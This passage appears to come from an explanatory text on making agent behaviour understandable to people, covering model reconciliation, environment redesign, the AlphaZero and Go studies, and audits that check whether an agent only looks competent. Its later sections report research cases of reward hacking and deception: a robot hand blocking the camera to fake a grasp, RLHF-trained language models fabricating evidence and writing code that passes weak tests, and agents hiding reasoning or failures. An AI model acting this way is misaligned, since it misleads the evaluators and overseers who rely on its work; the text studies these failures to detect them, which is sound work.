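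Most participants who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. Some received an incomplete explanation, which showed that the plan would work but not always that it was the best. They generally recognised this, so they weren't simply answering "optimal" whenever the robot explained itself. Most also said they trusted the robot more by the end, although there was no comparison group without explanations.

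The counts used to compare the plans are small and doubtful. The papers report 382 cases that needed a full explanation, 25 balanced plans and 40 expected plans, a total of 447, but 27 people looking at 12 maps each would produce only 324. With 25 balanced plans, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between balanced and optimal plans.

About a third of the time, participants asked for an explanation even when the plan was already the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this to caution, since participants faced a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, and to the effort of finding the best route. The second reason matters beyond this game, because model reconciliation assumes that a person with the right facts will see that the plan is optimal, and some people won't.

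### Changing the workspace

A developer can sometimes rearrange the agent's environment so that people expect what it was already going to do. The barriers suggested earlier for the robot waiter's restaurant are an example from *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020). They make the robot's behavior understandable to every customer, so no one has to ask for an explanation.

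The restaurant pays for the barriers once, while an unexplained detour can puzzle people on every trip. Kulkarni and colleagues assume that the puzzlement fades as the same person sees the detour again. If each repetition counts for γ times the previous one, the total over T trips is

(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

times the first surprise. With γ = 0.9, ten trips add up to 6.5 first surprises, and no number of trips can reach 10. In their restaurant simulation, the program left the room alone when the robot served each customer once, and chose two barriers when it served each customer up to ten times.

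Suppose the penalty for installing the barriers equals that of five first surprises. The barriers then become worthwhile on the seventh trip. If they also lengthen each trip, adding a penalty of 0.1 of a first surprise each time, they are worthwhile for between 9 and 49 trips. Beyond that, the extra distance keeps adding up, but customers have stopped caring about the detour. Kulkarni and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated delivery task, where the program made changes when the task was repeated fewer times but none when it was repeated 50 times. But their model has the same observer throughout. In a restaurant with new customers every day, each customer would be surprised for the first time, so the case for barriers would keep growing.

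They also tested three standard planning problems. Over ten repetitions, the chosen changes had these average effects.

| Task | Inexplicability | Cost of the robot's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | −85% | +10% |
| Moving on a grid | −59% | No change |
| Delivering packages | −39% | +15% |

The changes did not hinder the robot on the grid because they only removed moves that the observer wrongly thought it could make. The researchers say that in practice, making such changes might mean notifying people, which is a form of explanation. No people took part in these tests. The score also grows exponentially with the number of unexpected steps, so a few very strange plans can dominate the averages.

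### Teaching people to see why a move is good

When AlphaGo played move 37 in Seoul, the commentators could see every stone, so correcting what they knew about the board would not have helped. They didn't understand where the move led, and the agent's developers would have had to teach them that.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the sequences of moves it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They then applied two filters. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. It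 also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

Four grandmasters, all among the top 0.004% of ranked players, then worked through three phases:

1. They solved chess puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each.
2. They saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without any description of the concept.
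3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

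In one puzzle, AlphaZero chose a move that looked wasteful but was right. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more advanced square, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, which in one continuation let White sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the move clever.

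The gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is probably not just luck, but it is less certain than the paper's standard error of 0.12 implies. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, and with those results the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. When they taught the weaker program, they compared the chosen examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The same comparison could have tested this possibility with the grandmasters, but they did not run it.

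*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, notes that grandmasters in the last phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. They had evidently stopped dismissing the move but didn't yet trust it enough to play it. For a developer who wants people to accept an agent's actions rather than copy them, it may be enough that people stop dismissing them.

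### Professional Go after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied a much larger group, analysing more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo estimated how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the arrival of other superhuman programs in 2017.

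Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in their records contains. Before the programs arrived, novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which left novel moves only 0.09 points worse.

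Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this improvement. About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games no longer follow any known sequence by move 21. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the programs' preferred line.

This is good evidence that experts can learn from play they at first find strange, but weaker evidence about explanation. Professionals could also study with programs that evaluate any move they ask about, and nobody knows how much they would have learned from AlphaGo's games alone. Because KataGo judged the quality of play, part of the rise may reflect players adopting preferences that strong programs share. Learning also took effort. Even Lee Sedol, one of the best players, said of AlphaGo's style that "it took time for me to adjust."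 A warehouse worker who sees a robot for ten minutes a day won't put that much effort into studying it.

### When explanation fails

An explanation is useless if it arrives after the person has reacted. A driver who sees a car swerve towards her will brake before she can read a message about it. Developers may be able to explain such an action in advance, as Siu and colleagues suggest, but only if they can foresee it.

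In some tasks, an agent has no way to explain its actions. In Hanabi, Ann can't tell Ben that her odd hint is a tactic called a finesse, because the rules allow her to communicate only through hints. She could teach him the tactic before the game, and an agent's developer could similarly give new partners a page of conventions. If partners can't be taught beforehand, the agent should avoid the finesse.

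A large audience causes a different problem, because observers with different models may each need a different explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. Combining the explanations won't always work, since a fact added for one person can make the plan look wrong to another. The agent may have to list every difference between its model and theirs, and few people will read such a list.

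Explanation also fails when people understand the action and still object, as with the customer who wants a parcel sooner than the battery-saving robot will bring it.

The most serious failure is a false explanation that people believe. The condition for model reconciliation doesn't require the changes to the observer's model to be true. The hospital robot needs two facts to justify the long corridor, but it could also justify it with one lie, that a fire alarm has closed every other route. An agent rewarded for short explanations that people accept would have a reason to tell that lie. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that the mental models an agent uses to explain itself also allow it to deceive. The search that Chakraborti and colleagues use avoids deliberate lies, because it includes only changes that bring the observer's model closer to the agent's own. But if the agent's model is wrong,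 the agent will sincerely justify a real mistake, and a supervisor who might have stopped the robot will let it carry on.

### Choosing between explaining and retraining

A developer should consider explaining an action only if the explanation is true, can reach people before they react, and addresses the reason they object. Otherwise, the remaining options are to change the workspace, correct the reward, or train the action out.

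If it passes, the choice depends on cost. Explaining is better when

N × d > M × k + N × q × h

The left side is the return lost by retraining, where N is the number of times the agent would take the action and d is how much worse the accepted alternative is each time. On the right side, M is the number of people who need the explanation and k is the loss from explaining the action to each of them. People may still react badly on a fraction q of occasions, with a loss of h each time they do.

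The delivery robot earns 10 points on its odd route and 8 on its ordinary route, so d is 2. Retraining it therefore loses 200 points over 100 trips. If explaining the odd route to five employees loses 10 points per employee, and they still stop the robot on 10% of trips, losing the 10 points it would have earned each time, the total loss is 50 + 100 = 150 points, so explaining is the better choice. With 50 visitors instead of five employees, the loss would be 500 + 100 = 600 points, and the developer should retrain the robot. Replacing the individual explanations with an equally effective wall sign, at a loss of 60 points, would reduce the total to 160 and make explaining the better choice again.

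The developer has to measure q with real people, and q can fall as they get used to the robot. The trial should include some actions that really are mistakes, each with an equally fluent explanation. If people accept those too, a low q shows only that they approve of anything the robot explains.

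## Checking that the agent does not merely look competent

An agent can avoid a penalty for perceived mistakes by choosing better actions, or by making its mistakes where observers won't notice them. Both remove the penalty, so training doesn't favour the first over the second. A developer therefore has to find out which one the agent has learned, using information that didn't affect the penalty.

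### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an agent trains on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its behaviour. When people see only part of what the agent does, they have to guess the rest, so the agent learns to maximise its *apparent return*, the return they would estimate from what they see.

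Evaluators can be wrong in either direction. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same thing in reverse. Averaged over many episodes,

apparent return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained policy with the best policy for the task.

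- *Deceptive inflation*: the trained policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return. Evaluators have come to overrate the result.
- *Overjustification*: the trained policy has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true return. The agent has paid a real cost to make a good impression.

If the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, then by the equation above, either the overestimation error has risen or the underestimation error has fallen, so the policy must show at least one of the two failures. Lang and colleagues prove this for settings in which the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

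Overjustification can be harmful even though the evaluator ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on the details of last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

### An agent that pays to look good

In one of their examples, a software agent has installed one program and can try to install a second. The attempt succeeds half the time. A success scores 5 points, a failure loses 1, and skipping the installation scores 0. The evaluator sees only a log, which by default reports errors but not successes. The agent can ask for a detailed log that also reports successes, but the evaluator dislikes reading it, so a success then scores only 4.

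The true values of the two ways to install are:

- With the default log: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2
- With the detailed log: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5

When the second program isn't in the log, the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from a skipped installation. Suppose they think a quiet success is only 10% likely. A quiet success then looks worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, and installing with the default log has an apparent value of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25. The table also shows the result for a probability of 90%.

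| Choice | True value | Apparent value, 10% trust | Apparent value, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With a distrustful evaluator, the agent learns to give up half a point to produce a detailed log proving that it did the work, which is overjustification. Once trust passes 30%, it learns instead to skip the installation and let the evaluator assume it succeeded, which is deceptive inflation. The best choice is to attempt the installation without the detailed log, but this doesn't look best to the evaluator at any level of trust, because a quiet success produces the same log as skipping, and only an attempt can produce an error message.

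Making evaluators more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. In a second example, the agent can suppress error messages. A visible failure loses 5 points and a hidden one loses 6, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. An evaluator who sees no message and thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely estimates a loss of 3, so hiding the failure looks better than showing it. The agent stops hiding failures only when the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 5/6, or about 83%. But if the installation rarely works and the agent should not attempt it at all, an evaluator this suspicious also rates doing nothing badly. The agent may then attempt the installation and fail openly to show that it isn't hiding anything.

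Lang and colleagues also tried a correction that makes the program that learns the reward account for what the evaluator saw and believed. In the first example, this led the agent to install with the default log at both levels of trust. In the second example, the agent still hid failures because the evaluator's choices don't show whether they mind an agent that is ready to suppress errors. A successful installation looks the same to them either way. The evaluators were simulated, and the program was given their exact beliefs, which a developer would not know. Showing people more of what happens is a simpler remedy where it is possible.

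### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from a real training run. In a project with DeepMind, people repeatedly watched two short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

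*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later account, notes that the evaluators could not judge depth because they saw the scene from a single viewpoint. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture as depth cues and reports that this dealt with the problem. OpenAI's post doesn't say how often the robot only appeared to grasp the object, or how well it grasped after the change, so the case shows that such behaviour can arise but not how common it is.

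Evaluators in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) were told to judge the simulated walking and reaching robots only on events they saw in the clip. This makes judgements more consistent, but it also means that nothing off camera can count against the agent.

### Answers that persuade without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the same effect with language models and human evaluators. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

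The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards. One imitated people's judgements of arguments like these, and the other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers first watched evaluators work and found that the evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. The training reward therefore depended only on whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests, out of an average of 34.

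The researchers then hired 35 people experienced in reading tasks and ten students who knew the programming language. Readers had three minutes to judge each answer and programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. Programmers could also run the code and write their own tests. No one in either group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
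|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. With the first reading reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise.

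Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. Programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the models' errors had become harder to find. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

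The researchers also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward was probably responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

This is strong evidence that an ordinary training method can produce deceptive inflation, but the effect may differ in size in other settings. The models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, and the evaluators worked under time limits. The programming result is also based on ten people and barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049).

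*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48% over the baseline. When tested as a shopping assistant, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements that create a false impression.

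A system that describes its moves precisely and expresses doubt, as in the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, may mislead people less. Approval rewards would not have helped in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because each answer was a single step.

Penalising a language model for reasoning that looks bad can teach it to hide the reasoning instead of changing what it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out practices for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one is to keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers.

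### An audit

A developer can't rule out these failures by looking at a few examples, because behaviour that fools evaluators can also fool the developer. Automatic detectors may not help either. Wen and colleagues tested one that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It was almost perfect at finding bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

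The five checks below each compare the penalised agent with one that had the same training without the penalty. They start with the cheapest.

#### 1. Measure true return and perceived quality separately

In the programming task, the full set of tests measured true return. A developer who counted only the two easy tests would have concluded that the model had improved.

To measure perceived quality, the developer can use rating scales such as those of Attig and colleagues, but should also ask observers to estimate the return. The estimated and actual returns are then in the same unit, so the developer can calculate both of Lang and colleagues' errors, overestimation and underestimation. The developer should keep these errors separate because they can cancel out. If observers overrate one episode by 3 points and underrate another by 3, the average difference is zero, although each error averages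 1.5.

The penalty is meant to reduce the underestimation error. It has gone wrong if the overestimation error rises or if true return falls below the limit the developer set before training.

#### 2. Have experts judge flagged and unflagged actions again

Experts should judge a random sample of the actions that observers flagged and those they didn't, without knowing which are which or which agent took them. They need every camera angle, the complete logs, a record of what the agent knew at the time, and as long as they want to decide. It also helps to show them how the agent usually behaves in similar situations, because Lang and colleagues show that an ideal evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly would estimate its return correctly on average, even without seeing what happened.

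The unflagged actions matter most. In an invented example, observers flag 100 of the unpenalised agent's 1,000 actions and 40 of the penalised agent's 1,000. Experts find that half of each agent's flagged actions are real mistakes, as are 2% of the unpenalised agent's unflagged actions and 8% of the penalised agent's. The unpenalised agent therefore made 50 + 18 = 68 real mistakes and the penalised agent made 20 + 77 = 97, so real mistakes rose by 43% even though flags fell by 60%.

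A higher rate of real mistakes among unflagged actions is the clearest sign that the agent has learned to hide them. If the rate stays the same but most of the actions the agent stopped taking were good, the penalty is removing the wrong behaviour.

#### 3. Use observers whose judgements played no part in training

An agent may learn to exploit errors that the observer model makes but people do not. New human observers will reveal this, because they will keep objecting to actions that the model no longer flags. If perceived mistakes fall sharply according to the model but only slightly according to the new observers, the agent has learned to exploit the model rather than to avoid actions that people read as mistakes.

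New observers can share the weaknesses of the old ones. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model's wrong programs passed tests that it had never seen in training, because the programmers who wrote them tended to write the same kinds of simple test as other people. A second group watching the robot hand through the same camera would have made the same error as the first. Some of the new observers should therefore have a different view of the task or a different way of checking it.

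#### 4. Compare ratings before and after the outcome

Observers should rate each action or episode both before and after they learn how it ended. What they learn has to include anything the agent could have concealed. In the robot-hand task, this would mean showing them the scene from the side or having the robot try to lift the object.

Once raters see the outcome, they should rate good actions that looked like mistakes higher, as happened with AlphaGo's move 37, and bad actions that looked fine lower. Luck will push individual ratings up or down, but it should mostly average out over many episodes. If average ratings fall after the outcome for the penalised agent but not for the unpenalised one, the penalty has probably trained the agent to look better than it is.

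#### 5. Test with real partners and report the team's results

Partners, unlike observers, can affect the result, so the developer should report what the team achieved as well as how much people liked the agent. The figures should include people who gave up partway through, since leaving them out would make an unpopular agent look better.

The penalty should improve the team's result, or at least not lower it by more than the agreed limit. If the result falls further, the penalty has failed, even if partners rate the agent more highly. This may happen because partners who see fewer odd actions stop checking the agent's work, so the developer should also record how many of the agent's real mistakes they catch.

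### Reading the results for three agents

Suppose a developer trains three versions of a delivery robot: one with no penalty, one with a moderate penalty and one with a heavy one. The numbers in the table are invented, with returns in points per trip and counts per 1,000 actions. The developer measures true return on trips where nobody interferes, and the team's result on trips where staff can stop the robot.

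| Measure | No penalty | Moderate penalty | Heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10.0 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Return that new observers estimate before the outcome | 7.5 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Return that they estimate after the outcome | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Actions that the observer model flags | 60 | 25 | 5 |
| Actions that new observers flag | 62 | 28 | 21 |
| Real mistakes among actions that new observers flag | 15 | 12 | 8 |
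| Real mistakes among actions that they don't flag | 10 | 9 | 37 |
| Team's result with real partners | 8.1 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

A developer who looked only at the observers' first estimates and the observer model's flags would choose the heavily penalised robot.

The unpenalised robot is better than it looks. Observers underrate it by 2.5 points and change their minds once they know the outcome. Experts consider 47 of the 62 flagged actions good. But staff stop the robot before they know the outcome, so the team gets only 8.1 of a possible 10 points.

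With a moderate penalty, the number of good actions that observers flag falls from 47 to 16. The robot's true return falls by 0.4 points, but the team gains 0.9 because staff interfere less. By Lang and colleagues' definition, this robot may well count as overjustifying its behaviour, since observers underrate it less and its true return is lower. But their definition compares returns that don't depend on how people react, so it leaves out the gain from reduced interference. That gain is larger than the loss in true return, which makes this robot the best of the three.

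The heavily penalised robot fails all five checks. Its true return is 2.1 points below the unpenalised robot's, more than any reasonable limit would allow, yet observers overrate it by 1.7 points. The observer model flags 5 actions, while new observers flag 21. Experts find 45 real mistakes, 37 of which observers missed, compared with 25 real mistakes for the unpenalised robot. Observers lower their estimate by 1.4 points when they learn the outcome, and the team does worse than it would with no penalty.

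Real results would be less clear. If experts review 1,000 actions from each robot and the mistakes are independent, the difference between 25 and 21 could easily be due to chance. The difference between 21 and 45 is about three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance.

The developer could keep the moderate version, or try to repair the heavy one by lowering the weight, showing observers more of what the robot does, and adding the 37 missed mistakes to the observer model's training data. The repaired robot would need another audit with new observers, because its training would include judgements from the first audit. Auditing dozens of versions with the same observers and choosing the one they rate highest causes the same problem more slowly, so it is worth reserving one group of observers until the developer has chosen a final version.
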